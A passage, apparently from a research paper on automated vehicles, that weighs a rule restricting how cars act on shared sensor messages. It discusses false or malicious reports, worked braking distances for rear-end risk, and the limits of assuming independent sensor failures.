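The platoon test supports the rule, since a false message that sped a car up caused a crash, while one that slowed it down caused a delay. The results for object lists are also encouraging, because one dishonest sender could rarely hide a real vehicle that others reported. CoSel, from the closed-loop tests, comes close to following the rule because it uses shared data only to reject plans. It still drove better with roadside detections.

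However, a worst-case planner gains little under the rule, because messages would mainly save it time and the rule forbids using them for that. The benefit goes to cars that accept some risk to drive at normal speeds, as commercial self-driving cars probably do.

The remaining problem is false braking. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second receives a false report of a hidden vehicle, and a human driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react is following 10 metres behind. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops within 8.3 metres. The driver behind then has only 3.3 metres left to stop after reacting, and will hit the car. If the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the driver can avoid it by braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared. Designers could therefore limit the car to gentle braking until its own sensors confirm the hazard. Gentle braking would stop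 the car before the crossing point if the report arrived at least 30 metres away, because the car would travel 5 metres during its half-second reaction time and 25 metres while braking.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A false report could halt a car in the middle of an intersection or on a railway crossing, so the rule should apply only before the car enters such a place.

Designers might also relax the rule where the evidence is strong. If two independent sensors each miss one vehicle in 100, both will miss only one in 10,000, which meets the limit of one in 1,000. But failures are not always independent, since a single truck can block both sensors and one attacker may control both radios.
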